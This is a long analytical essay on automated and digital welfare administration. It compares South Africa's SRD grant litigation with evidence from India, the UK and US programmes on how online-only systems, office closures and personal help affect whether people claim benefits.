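In March 2023, SASSA approved 8.3 million of 14 million applicants, leaving about 5.7 million without the grant. The Citizen reported in 2024 that the Department of Social Development, which runs the appeals, had received roughly 10 million appeals and approved "around 2%". It also reported about 112,000 approvals in the last financial year, which would be closer to 1 percent of 10 million. In August 2026, the claimants' lawyer put the number of appeals at a million a month and the refusal rate at 99 percent (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal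 as state challenges historic*). The number of people who appeal may be much lower than the number of appeals, because SASSA decides on the grant monthly and one person can appeal many times.

A department official attributed the low success rate to thorough checks. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, called it a "massive red flag". The rate alone cannot show who is right, because if an appeal repeats the same check on the same data, almost everyone will lose, whether the first decision was right or wrong. UK tribunals, by contrast, can consider new medical evidence.

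In 2021, researchers at the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit separately estimated that the system might be wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 percent. They inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often South Africans move in and out of work. They did not examine individual refusals, and the rules have since changed, so the estimate is a reason to audit the present system but a poor guide to its exact error rate.

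### The High Court ruling of January 2025

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, sued the government in 2023. On January 23, 2025, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. He agreed that a programme spending public money needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government was using some of them to keep eligible people out and save money.

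Two of his orders made small changes to the regulations. He added "or at the offices of the Agency" after the words requiring an application "on the electronic platform", and deleted "not" from the sentence saying that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence.

His other orders went further:

- Income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support means regular money she has a legal right to. A gift or one-off payment is neither.
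- The provisions for checking databases and bank accounts are invalid.
- The government may not limit payments to the amount in that year's budget.
- SASSA must produce a plan within four months to deal with late and missing payments.
- The government must also plan increases in the grant and the income limit, which had both fallen behind prices.

The claimants did not win everything. They wanted the court to strike out the questions about gifts and other help, but Twala thought SASSA could reasonably ask them as long as it did not treat every answer as income.

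The government had conceded that its appeal process was too narrow and should become a full rehearing with new evidence. It then cited this promised appeal in response to other complaints, arguing, for example, that the tribunal could resolve conflicts between bank and government records. Twala replied that the delay between application and appeal would still harm applicants.

The evidence that the government deliberately kept people out is harder to assess. When the new rules took effect in April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. But the same rules cut the income limit to R350 (it rose to R624 after another lawsuit), so the online requirement cannot explain the whole fall. Twala relied more on the fact that the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million people when it thought 18.3 million were below the limit.

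A practical objection to Twala's order on the bank and database checks is that it would leave SASSA with only the applicant's declaration and questionnaire, unless the government wrote new rules. For the bank check, the claimants had proposed that SASSA report on how it was fixing the faults and set the results aside until the court was satisfied, but Twala struck down the provision itself. The Treasury warned of a high risk of fraud, and the government asked for at least 12 months to respond if it lost its appeal.

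### "Administrative paralysis" or an added option?

The government's appeal suspended Twala's orders. At the Supreme Court of Appeal on August 25, 2026, Herman van Eeden, representing SASSA and the department, said about 15 million people were on the system. He argued that replacing the automated process with human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis", as reported in GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Gilbert Marcus, representing the Treasury, said applicants could already get help from self-service kiosks at SASSA offices, email, outreach programmes and call centres.

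Judge Pieter Meyer asked why staff could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Responding to the government, Brickhill said the order would leave the online system running and give new applicants who could not use it another option. He also said SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices.

The two sides described different amounts of work. The numbers of people in the table below come from the case and from SASSA, but the minutes and the share who would apply in person are invented. Each employee is assumed to work 140 hours a month.

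| Task | Cases a month | Minutes each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a quarter of new applicants in person | 20,000 | 30 | About 70 |
| Decide every appeal individually | 1,000,000 | 10 | About 1,200 |
| Examine everyone on the system by hand | 15,000,000 | 5 | About 8,900 |

Van Eeden's warning applies to the last row, but Twala's order on applications is closer to the first. The real number would be higher at first because people who had never managed to apply online would also come, and SASSA would need offices within reach of rural applicants. Even at five times the estimate, this would take far fewer people than manually checking everyone. Individual appeals would be a much larger job unless SASSA first reduced the number of disputed refusals.

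The government also argued in its papers that digital access was no barrier because the claimants had cited complaints that applicants posted on X. This is weak evidence, since people without internet access cannot post complaints on X.

The Treasury's largest cost estimate, R139 billion a year, is mainly for paying more people a larger grant. Its lower estimate, R70.6 billion, is the cost of paying 16.8 million people R350 a month each, without an increase. As of March 2025, the grant cost R35.2 billion a year. If offices helped more eligible people apply, that cost would rise, and the Treasury has good reason to worry about this. Brickhill responded that a government that needs to limit the number of recipients should change the eligibility rules openly.

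The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by November 25, 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028, but the Treasury insisted that a replacement policy wait for the ruling. Applicants therefore still have to apply online, almost two years after Twala ruled that they should have another choice. Meanwhile, Parliament has asked for monthly reports on queues and kiosks and quarterly reports on appeals (Magwagwa, 2026).

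SASSA's contracts with the banks also provide for checks every six months on other grants, including those for children, disabled people and pensioners. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Treasury pushed the agency into these checks by attaching conditions to its budget.

### Three remedies that solve different problems

The ruling combined three remedies that are easy to confuse. A person who cannot use the website needs another way to apply, such as an office counter. A person whose record is wrong or misleading needs another way to prove a fact, such as a payslip or a receipt. If the agency still refuses her, she needs to be able to appeal to a body that will consider the new evidence.

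| Claimant's problem | Applying in person | Another way to prove the fact | Appeal with new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phone or internet | Yes | No | No, because there is no refusal to appeal |
| Database still shows an old job | No, if staff run the same check | Yes | Yes, but later |
| Burial money in her account | No, if staff run the same check | Yes, if the rules exclude such money | Yes, on the same condition, but later |
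| Identity scanner cannot read her face or fingerprint | Only if staff can use another method | Yes | Yes, but later |

In a survey in the Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJ SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), a quarter of the people who had never been paid the current version of the grant said they had not applied for it, and about 70 percent of them were eligible in a given month. Asked why they had not applied, 14.6 percent said they had no device and 17.5 percent said they did not know how. Staff at a counter could probably help both groups, but would be less likely to reach the 23.3 percent who did not think they qualified or the 11.7 percent who expected a refusal.

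The other three-quarters had presumably applied without success. Some must have been ineligible, but an in-person counter would do little for the rest if its staff ran the same checks. As a party to the lawsuit, the Institute has an interest in these results, but they still suggest that online access alone is not the main obstacle.

South Africa's government argued that people could prove the facts by getting the relevant database corrected and then appealing. This might work for an outdated student-aid record. If the record shows an old job, the applicant may depend on a former employer to send the correction. Twala called it absurd to make applicants responsible for maintaining the government's records. A correction would not have helped Sibya, because her bank's record of the R1,000 was accurate.

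None of the three remedies helps people whom SASSA has approved but not paid. Twala put them at 10 to 15 percent of successful applicants each month. According to GroundUp's *R4.8-billion meant for social grants goes unspent*, the department still owed grant recipients R3.1 billion for the 2025/26 financial year, enough for about 8.4 million monthly payments.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

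India has tested a digital identity check on a similar scale. Poor households there buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers, some of whom sell part of the grain elsewhere at a higher price. The state of Jharkhand tried to prevent this by having buyers scan a fingerprint, which a machine compared with their record in Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the change for their paper *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). They worked with the state to introduce the machines in random order across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Roughly two-thirds of the sub-districts got the machines early, and the rest served as a comparison. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups were probably due to the machines.

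The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage, the grain that the government supplied but households did not receive. It slightly increased the time and trouble it took the average household to buy rations. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

A fingerprint check can confirm that the right person came to the shop, but a dealer can still give her 18 kilograms and record 20. At first, the state also kept sending dealers their full allocation regardless of what the machines had recorded.

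Jharkhand had fallbacks. Any household member with a linked number could collect the food, and someone whose fingerprint failed could use a code sent to a registered phone. Shops without a connection could work offline. These arrangements could help an old man with worn fingertips if his daughter could go instead. They were less useful to a household with no linked number, because both the fingerprint and the code required the family to have registered already.

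In 2017, the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Suppose a dealer receives 1,000 kilograms and the machine records sales of 800. The state assumes he has 200 left and sends only 800 the next month. If he has already diverted the other 200, he loses a chance to do it again, but his customers may also receive too little grain.

This change coincided with a large fall in leakage, but genuine beneficiaries also received less food. The state did not introduce it at random, so the evidence for its effects is weaker than for the fingerprint requirement. Still, the result shows why an agency should not count every reduction in spending as fraud prevented. South African officials said stricter verification was one reason the government spent R4.8 billion less than planned on grants in 2025/26, and that saving would include any money it wrongly withheld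 from eligible people.

### India's 2025 ruling on digital identity checks

Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, tried to open a bank account in 2023. The bank's identity check required her to blink at a camera to show that she was a live person, but her injuries prevented her from blinking. Her case reached India's Supreme Court together with one brought by Amar Jain, a blind lawyer who had trouble with similar checks.

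In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, India's Supreme Court ruled on April 30, 2025 that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. It issued 20 directions to the government and regulators. Organisations must let people prove they are live without blinking, accept thumbprints in place of signatures, and keep a paper-based option. When a disabled person fails a digital identity check because it is inaccessible, an official must be able to review and override the rejection.

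These directions cover another way to apply, another form of proof and a human review. They concern customer checks by banks, phone companies and similar services, so they do not create a general right to a review of welfare decisions. But a claimant who cannot open a bank account may have trouble receiving a benefit that the government pays through banks.

A human alternative also carries a risk, since someone could pretend to be unable to blink to avoid a fraud check. An official can reduce this risk by comparing documents or meeting the applicant, neither of which requires blinking.

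### Universal Credit claimants online

The UK designed Universal Credit to be "digital by default", so claimants apply and report changes through an online account. Unlike in the South African system, people make most of the decisions, so Universal Credit offers evidence on what online access requires of claimants even when decisions are not automated.

Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024), in *Precarious Experiences*, interviewed 11 claimants and surveyed another 66, starting in late summer 2020. Participants described how dealing with the department online could leave them with less power when illness, unemployment or lack of money had already left them less able to cope. Some features of the online account also made it harder for them to use help from people they knew.

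Three interviewees and 12 survey respondents, together 19 percent of all participants, had needed help to make their first claim. All of them had managed to claim in the end. Many of the survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample probably included too many confident internet users. It also could not show how many people never completed a claim. The first interviews took place during the pandemic, when in-person help was harder to get than usual.

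Watson and colleagues asked participants about four possible changes: community help with the first claim, other ways to communicate with the department, delegated access, and a way for a claimant and a helper to view the account together. Delegated access would let a claimant authorise someone to use the account on her behalf. The researchers illustrated the possible harms of these changes as well as the benefits. A controlling partner with full access, for example, could alter a claim or read private messages. The department could limit this risk by letting the claimant choose what a helper may see and do, and by making it easy to withdraw permission.

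## Studies of removing and adding personal help

To estimate how many people go without a benefit because nobody helped them, researchers have to compare people who had help with similar people who did not.

The most reliable way to measure the effect of personal help is to offer it at random. When a government has already taken help away, economists can compare places that lost it with places that kept it, before and after the change. Suppose the number of food-aid recipients falls from 1,000 to 950 in a county that loses its caseworkers, and rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in a county that keeps them. If recipient numbers in the first county would otherwise have risen as they did in the second, the loss of caseworkers reduced them by about 150. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and that assumption is its weak point.

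### How Indiana lost its caseworkers

In 2006, Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, complained of high error rates, fraud and "very poor service" in the state's welfare system. Each local caseworker had a list of families and met them in person to help them with the forms. Officials worried that these relationships invited fraud, and one caseworker had helped members of a church congregation defraud the state of $62,000. Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract for IBM to process applications and recertifications online and by phone. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, but the state still made the final decisions on eligibility.

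According to Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), the new system split cases into tasks in a computerised queue, and claimants spoke to a different operator each time they called. Refusal letters did not say what the claimant had done wrong. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, even though the call centres were losing track of documents. About 11,000 documents were waiting in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009. One woman missed her recertification interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She called to explain but still lost her benefits.

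IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009, after converting 59 of its 92 counties, and decided to end the contract that December. Local offices then took back the eligibility work. Wu and Meyer used records on nearly 3 million recipients to compare the converted counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous. The table shows how much the change reduced enrolment. TANF is cash aid for poor families with children, and Medicaid is public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes.

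| Programme | After one year | Average over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 15% | 10% | 3%, which could be chance |
| TANF | 24% | 19% | No difference |
| Medicaid | 4% | 3% | 2% |

TANF probably recovered because it limits how long a family can receive aid. Most of the families on it when IBM took over would have left within a few years anyway, and the families who replaced them had not dealt with the call centres.

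Much of the difference between the programmes came at recertification. Monthly exits were higher than they would otherwise have been by about seven per 1,000 SNAP recipients and more than ten per 1,000 TANF recipients, while Medicaid exits hardly changed. Families on TANF had to recertify every six months and report every change in income. Most people on Medicaid recertified once a year, so they had fewer chances to lose a form.

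To test whether TANF families were less able to cope with the new system, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the change. Over the next three years, the new system cut this group's TANF enrolment by 11.5 percent and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, but had almost no effect on their Medicaid enrolment. Because these were the same people, the programmes' procedures must explain most of the difference.

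The comparison between counties is fairly credible. SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups before the change, and unemployment continued to move in parallel through the recession that followed. Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed no effect. The Medicaid result is the least certain, because it could be due to chance if one treats counties that switched at the same time as a single group.

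It is harder to say which part of the change caused the harm, because Indiana moved to remote service, brought in a contractor, required people to send their documents again for scanning and ran call centres that could not answer all their calls. A well-staffed phone service might have lost far fewer people. The falls in enrolment also include some people who were not eligible, as the share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. The 15 percent is therefore not a count of wrongful refusals.

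### What happens when a Social Security office closes

The Social Security Administration's field offices help people apply for disability benefits. Their staff check work histories and finances and often collect medical records, but a state agency makes the medical decision. Closing an office therefore takes away help without changing who decides the claim.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 office closures since 2000. The agency tended to close offices with smaller populations and other offices nearby, so comparing areas that lost their nearest office with the rest of the country could mislead. Deshpande and Li instead compared them with areas that would lose their nearest office more than two years later. Nothing they measured consistently predicted which of these offices would close first.

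After a closure, disability applications from the area fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent. The declines lasted for at least the two years the study followed. Since awards fell by more than applications, the chance that an application would succeed also fell:

(1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93.

An applicant was therefore about 7 percent less likely to succeed than before. Deshpande and Li took this to mean that closures mostly discouraged people who would have qualified. It could also mean that some people still applied but sent weaker evidence because nobody helped them collect it. In either case, people who met the medical standard went without benefits. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

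The drive to the nearest open office grew by about ten minutes, but Deshpande and Li attributed only 4 percent of the fall in applications to this. They attributed 54 percent to crowding at the neighbouring offices and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Crowding also slows help for the many people who deal with their local office by phone. Applications fell in the areas that the neighbouring offices already served, too.

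With the crowding, visitors waited an average of only 4.8 minutes longer and applications took an average of only 3.4 days longer to process, but the number of applications that took more than 40 days rose by 70 percent.

The closures mainly saved the agency rent, because it generally offered staff jobs at other offices in the region. Deshpande and Li estimated that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. This estimate depends on the government's definition of who is disabled enough to deserve help. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closures produced a net gain, because they also stopped payments to people with milder conditions.

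The closures studied happened when fewer people could apply any other way. Supplemental Security Income, the disability programme for people with low incomes and few assets, did not accept online applications until April 2017. A closure today might do less harm to someone who is comfortable applying online.

### A website alongside the paper form

In October 2012, Virginia launched CommonHelp, a website where people could apply for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF together. The state kept its offices and paper forms. From January 2015, applicants could also upload their documents. Before that, someone who lived far from the county office had to mail them or travel there.

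Cholli and Wu (2026), in *Who Benefits from Digitizing Public Programs?*, reasoned that the website should have helped people more the farther they lived from an office. They compared neighbourhoods in the same county from 2010 to 2015, counting how many of the three benefits people received. For every ten miles from an office, the count rose by a further 1.7 percent for children and 2.0 percent for adults under 65. Across the state, less travel raised the total by about 1 percent.

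People aged 65 and over gained 0.1 percent per ten miles, indistinguishable from zero. They still had room to gain, since fewer than 30 percent of low-income Virginians over 65 received SNAP, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 55. Living far from an office was just as much of an obstacle for the older group.

The most likely reason is that many could not get online. In 2013, between 10 and 40 percent of low-income older Virginians had high-speed internet, depending on their age. In counties with better broadband, enrolment across all ages rose by 2.2 percent per ten miles, but in the other counties the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Cholli and Wu also divided the population into six groups by age and local broadband and found that digital access explained 84 percent of the variation in gains between the groups. This result is not conclusive, because a line drawn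 through only six points can fit well by chance.

Older people did not use CommonHelp, Virginia's online service, but they did not lose benefits because of it, since they could still use the paper form. In Indiana, enrolment fell when call centres and a website replaced the caseworkers. The two states differed in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason for an agency to add an online service before it considers removing any existing help.

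The method also cannot detect improvements that helped everyone equally, such as simpler wording, because it measures only the advantage of distant neighbourhoods over near ones. The website was originally designed for desktop computers, so the results may not apply to a service that works well on a phone.

### A letter, or a letter and someone to call

Older people do respond to other kinds of help. For *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment with 31,888 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not SNAP, and so were probably missing out on food aid. The participants were randomly divided into three equal groups. One received nothing. Another received a letter saying that they probably qualified and giving a state phone number to call to apply, and most of this group also got a reminder postcard. The third received almost the same letter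 and postcard, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff estimated the caller's benefit, filled in and submitted the application, helped collect documents and dealt with later questions from the state.

| | No letter | Letter only | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number in the letter | – | About 29% | 30% |
| Applied within nine months | 8% | 15% | 24% |
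| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |

Both letters prompted about the same share of people to call, so the difference in enrolment must come from what happened afterwards. Of the callers who reached a helper, 45 percent enrolled, compared with 23 percent of those who reached the state. The state approved about three-quarters of applications in every group, so help worked mainly by getting more people to apply, with little sign that it made each application more likely to succeed.

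Finkelstein and Notowidigdo roughly estimated the cost at $20 per additional enrolment for the letter alone and $60 for the letter with help. A budget manager might conclude that letters are three times better value, but once the state has sent the letters, it has to decide whether to pay for the help as well. For every 100 people:

- the letter alone brings in 4.7 additional people for about $94 (4.7 × $20);
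- the letter with help brings in 11.8 for about $708 (11.8 × $60);
- adding help therefore brings in another 7.1 people for $614, or about $86 each.

Older households on SNAP received about $1,500 a year on average, or $125 a month. The people who enrolled because of the trial tended to get less, but within a few months their benefits would still be worth more than the help cost. This comparison leaves out the government's cost of paying the benefits.

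Leaving out the postcard reduced the effect of the letter by about 20 percent, which suggests that some people had meant to call and forgotten. But about 70 percent of the people who got a letter never called for help, and they seemed to be poorer and sicker than those who did.

*Take-up of Social Benefits*, by Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, reports a similar result from two nationwide experiments with French jobseekers. A meeting with social services, where staff checked which benefits people qualified for and helped them apply, increased take-up of new benefits by 31 percent. An online calculator that gave people personalised information did not increase take-up. The jobseekers who stood to gain most from a meeting were the least likely to attend one.

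Information alone worked in Pennsylvania and failed in France, but the two trials are hard to compare. The Pennsylvania trial used a letter from the state about one benefit, which takes less effort to use than the French trial's website for working out several. Personal help worked better than information alone in both places.

### Interviews on demand in Los Angeles

Missouri refused food-aid applicants who had not managed to complete an interview, and Los Angeles County did the same on a large scale. Among people who applied through GetCalFresh, a website run by the non-profit Code for America, the county refused 34 percent in late 2018 and early 2019 for missing the interview and 6.5 percent for being ineligible. It set the interview time without asking the applicant and sent notice of it by post.

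Between October 2020 and May 2021, the county tested letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the trial, which covered 64,798 applications. The county still scheduled an interview for everyone, but it also sent a randomly chosen three-quarters a text or email with a number they could call to be interviewed sooner. About half of them called.

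After 30 days, the county had approved 55 percent of applicants who had the number and 49 percent of those who did not, a gain of 6.2 percentage points after adjusting for small differences between the groups. Within five days, it had approved 28 percent of those with the number and 14 percent of those without it. Some people without the number got their benefits later, often by reapplying, and after five months the gap had shrunk to 2.2 points. So of every 100 people offered the number, about four got food aid sooner and about two got aid they would not otherwise have received within five months. Each additional month of benefits was worth about $450 to a household.

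The 2.2-point estimate may be too low because the computer reassigned people in the comparison group when they applied again during the trial, and most of them then received the number.

Interviews on demand can lead to long waits if many applicants call at once. In December 2020, the state's unemployment agency warned people that their pandemic benefits might run out and linked to GetCalFresh. Calls to the interview line then rose three- or fourfold and waits grew, but on-demand interviews still helped applicants in the trial about as much as before. Missouri also let applicants choose when to call, but they could wait for hours. In Los Angeles, the average wait was two and a half minutes, on a line staffed partly by people the county had hired during the pandemic.

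Giannella and colleagues also checked whether the new line had taken staff away from the scheduled interviews. They found no clear harm to the comparison group, though their data could not rule out a drop of almost 4 percentage points in its approval rate. The trial also does not show what would happen if a county offered only interviews on demand, because everyone in the trial had a scheduled interview to fall back on.

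Earlier research found that abolishing the interview did not raise approvals. Giannella and colleagues suggest this is because the interview, though an obstacle for people who are at work when the phone rings, is also when a caseworker can notice a missing payslip and ask for it.

They do not give a cost per additional enrolment to compare with Pennsylvania's $60. They do point to the one-sided penalties for payment errors, which matter more under the 2025 budget law. *Paying for Payment Errors* (2026) calculates that a state now has a financial reason to enrol a household only if it expects to make smaller errors with that household, relative to the benefit, than it makes on average. In a state with a 10 percent error rate, enrolling a pensioner with a fixed income and an expected error of 2 percent would lower the rate. Enrolling Dana, whose warehouse shifts change every week, might raise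 it. The number of people on SNAP fell by 10 percent between June 2025 and April 2026 while unemployment rose slightly, and some commentators attribute the fall to the law.

### Does hassle keep out the people who need help least?

Economists have long disagreed about whether a tedious application is a fault or a useful filter. In 1982, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that it could be useful. Suppose applying for a $300 benefit takes ten hours. A plumber who can earn $40 an hour would lose $400 in earnings by applying, so he doesn't. A man without work gives up much less, so he applies. The agency has directed its money to the needier man without investigating either.

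Marianne Bertrand, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggested in 2004 that paperwork may deter the people who most need help. If a claim is expected to take ten hours of reading official letters, finding old payslips and making calls, a working plumber may finish it in three, while an unemployed man who is ill, short of sleep or about to lose his phone may give up.

The studies described so far support both sides:

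| Change | Who was lost or gained |
|---|---|
| Indiana made it harder to apply | The people lost were better off than other applicants |
| Indiana made it harder to recertify | The people lost were poorer and more often disabled than others who left |
| Social Security closed offices | Many of the people lost would probably have qualified |
| Pennsylvania sent letters and offered help | The people gained were less poor and less ill than those who enrolled unprompted |
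| Los Angeles offered flexible interviews | Gains were largest among people poor enough for emergency food aid |

Wu and Meyer think that hassle drives away both the people who need a benefit least, because it isn't worth the trouble to them, and the people who need it most, because they cannot manage the process. The less needy group is common among new applicants, but many of them have gone by recertification, so the people who fail at that stage are more often the neediest. In Indiana, the change lowered the average former income of new SNAP recipients by 8.9 percent, as better-off applicants dropped out. It also lowered the average former income of people leaving SNAP by 7.9 percent, as poorer recipients lost their benefits.

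This would explain why studies of applications and studies of recertification so often disagree, but it does not fit everything. The office closures affected new applicants, and they discouraged people who would have qualified. Disability forms are long and ask for medical details, so they may test a person's stamina and reading more than her need. A missed interview in Los Angeles also happened at the first application, and there the people in the most urgent need gained most from a more flexible system. (They were also due an interview sooner, which may be part of the reason.)

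*Screening Out the Needy* (2026) studied a stricter requirement, that some adults without dependants must work to keep their food aid. It found that the rule reduced participation by 7 percent, did not increase work and disproportionately excluded people with low incomes.

The "less needy" people in the Pennsylvania trial were still poor. Everyone in the trial was on Medicaid and probably entitled to food aid. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that people who enrolled because of a letter were only somewhat better off than those who enrolled without one. Their results also suggest that people underestimate what they would gain by applying, and that the neediest underestimate it most, so someone who doesn't apply may still need the money. However, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo calculated that the same letters would have done considerably more good if they had reached needier people.

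A government that wants to limit a benefit to poorer people could lower the income limit, as the claimants' lawyer argued in South Africa. Defenders of hassle would reply that agencies cannot measure need well enough to write it into a rule. This is most plausible for disability, which is hard to observe and expensive to verify, but the office closures suggest that hassle did a poor job of selecting who received disability benefits.

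On this evidence, hassle is hardest to justify at recertification, because the agency has already found the person eligible once and those who drop out tend to be worse off. If an agency can afford personal help at only one stage, recertification is a good choice.

### Shorter waits at Social Security in 2026

The Social Security Administration is moving much of its service online and to automated phone lines. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, calls this a "digital-first strategy" and says it has produced the best performance in the agency's history. The figures below for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 come from *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The 2024 count of online transactions comes from the agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*.

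| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer the national phone line | 28 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Wait at field offices | – | Down more than 30% |
| Online transactions | 441 million | 571 million |
| Disability claims awaiting a first decision | Nearly 1.2 million | 911,000 |

These are large improvements. In December 2025, the agency's inspector general found that its published phone figures for fiscal year 2025 were accurate, according to the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*. The audit came too early to cover the 2026 figures. Shorter queues also help people who need help from an employee. If someone can change her address online in two minutes, the employee who used to do it for her has time to help somebody else with a disability form.

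The agency's announcements calculate the improvement from different starting waits. The October figures start from 28 minutes in 2024. A statement reprinted in the Cibola Citizen starts from 34 minutes and reports a fall to 0.6 minutes in July 2026. NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026), based on a May release, starts from 42 minutes. Waits fell a long way from any of these figures, but the agency's percentage reductions (80, 98 and 84) are not comparable.

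The disability backlog figures have a similar problem. In August, the Social Security Administration's *Celebrating 91 Years of Social Security* (2026) put the backlog at 853,000, down from nearly 1.3 million. By October, the agency was reporting 911,000, down from nearly 1.2 million. Either the backlog grew over the summer or the agency changed how it counted.

An average wait also says little about whether callers got what they needed. Automation handled 40 percent of calls in the last fiscal year. At the end of 2025, nearly 90 percent of calls ended in self-service or a scheduled callback, according to MyChesCo's *SSA’s Stunning Year-End Shakeup*. How the average treats these calls can change it enormously. Take 100 invented callers:

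- 60 use the automated menu and do not wait;
- 25 accept a callback, which comes two hours later;
- 15 stay on hold for 30 minutes.

If the callbacks count as no wait, the average is 4.5 minutes (15 × 30 ÷ 100). If they count as two hours, the average is 34.5 minutes for all callers and 86 minutes for the 40 who wanted to speak to someone. All three averages are correct, but only the last measures the wait for callers whom the menu cannot help. A callback is still much better than two hours on hold, especially for someone with a prepaid phone.

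The average also doesn't show what happened to the 60 callers who used the menu. Some of them got an answer, and others may have hung up because the menu did not recognize their question. Counts of online transactions have the same limitation, since one person checking a payment ten times could add more to the total than someone who applies for a benefit once.

Average wait times at field offices leave out anyone who never gets in, such as a person who finds the office closed and goes home. If enough people stop coming, a closure could even lower the average wait. Wagner's *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano’s vow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Democratic senators demanded an explanation for office closures that they said broke a promise by Bisignano, and accused him of turning the public away.

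Deshpande and Li's results lend some support to the senators' objection but do not settle it. Most of the harm from the closures they studied came from crowding at neighbouring offices. The agency says its offices are now less crowded and it answers its phones faster, so a closure in 2026 might discourage fewer people. But many people who depend on Social Security are old or disabled, and CommonHelp had no measurable benefit for Virginians over 65. More pensioners are online now than in 2013, and over 105 million people have registered for an account with the agency, but that figure does not show how many people without an account still need in-person help.

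The agency could find out by repeating Deshpande and Li's comparison with its own records, which show where every disability applicant lives and which offices have closed. If applications and awards fall no more in areas that lost an office than they do elsewhere, the digital service is replacing the office successfully. If awards fall in those areas while the average wait gets shorter, people who qualify are going without benefits, and the wait figures will not show it.

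## Field studies of community intermediaries

Benefits Data Trust, the non-profit whose helpers raised food-aid enrolment in the Pennsylvania trial, closed in August 2024. The trial tested only help with applying, which an outsider can give without special access to the agency's computers. To correct a wrong automated decision, a community intermediary usually has to get agency staff to change a record.

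### From the first form to the appeal

Suppose that Carla, an adviser, runs a benefits desk at a community centre near Dana. At the centre's lunch club, she meets Dana's father and works out that he probably qualifies for food aid. He would not have gone to a benefits office on his own. Similarly, Castell and colleagues found that the French jobseekers with the most to gain from a meeting were the least likely to attend. Carla lends Dana's father a tablet, reads him the questions and photographs his pension letter.

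Dana comes in later with a letter saying her income is too high. Carla notices that Dana has only a few days left to ask for a hearing if she wants her payments to continue, so they send that request first. Then Carla sees that the agency has counted wages from the warehouse job Dana left in March. She helps Dana find her final payslip and asks the old employer to correct its wage return, because the next data match could otherwise repeat the mistake. If the agency still refuses, a legal-aid lawyer can represent Dana at the hearing, which may improve her chances.

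By then Carla has seen four clients with outdated wages from the same employer, and none of them knew about the others. Reporting the pattern may help people who have never heard of her, but a funder that pays her for each client gives her little reason to spend an afternoon on it. Her centre might not be able to sue over the fault either, because the appeals court in the Missouri case ruled that an advocacy group could not gain standing just by spending money on the problem.

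### Help to Claim and the end of face-to-face help

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales, and its Scottish counterpart to help people make new Universal Credit claims through a service called Help to Claim. When the service began in April 2019, it was available online, by phone and at local Citizens Advice offices, according to DWP's *New Help to Claim service provides extra Universal Credit support* (2019). In January 2022, DWP's *Funding boost to Citizens Advice to deliver ‘Help to Claim’ Universal Credit* announced £21.3 million for another year of the service, to be offered online and by phone. Since April 2022, claimants who need in-person help have had to go to a jobcentre.

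Bond (2022), writing for the charity Money and Mental Health in *The Universal Credit Help to Claim services is changing*, objected to providing the service remotely. Poor memory or concentration can make a remote service hard to use, and a phone adviser has fewer chances to notice that someone will struggle with their online account after the first payment. In the charity's survey, 57 percent of respondents on Universal Credit had needed help from family or friends to manage the account, and 27 percent needed it always or often.

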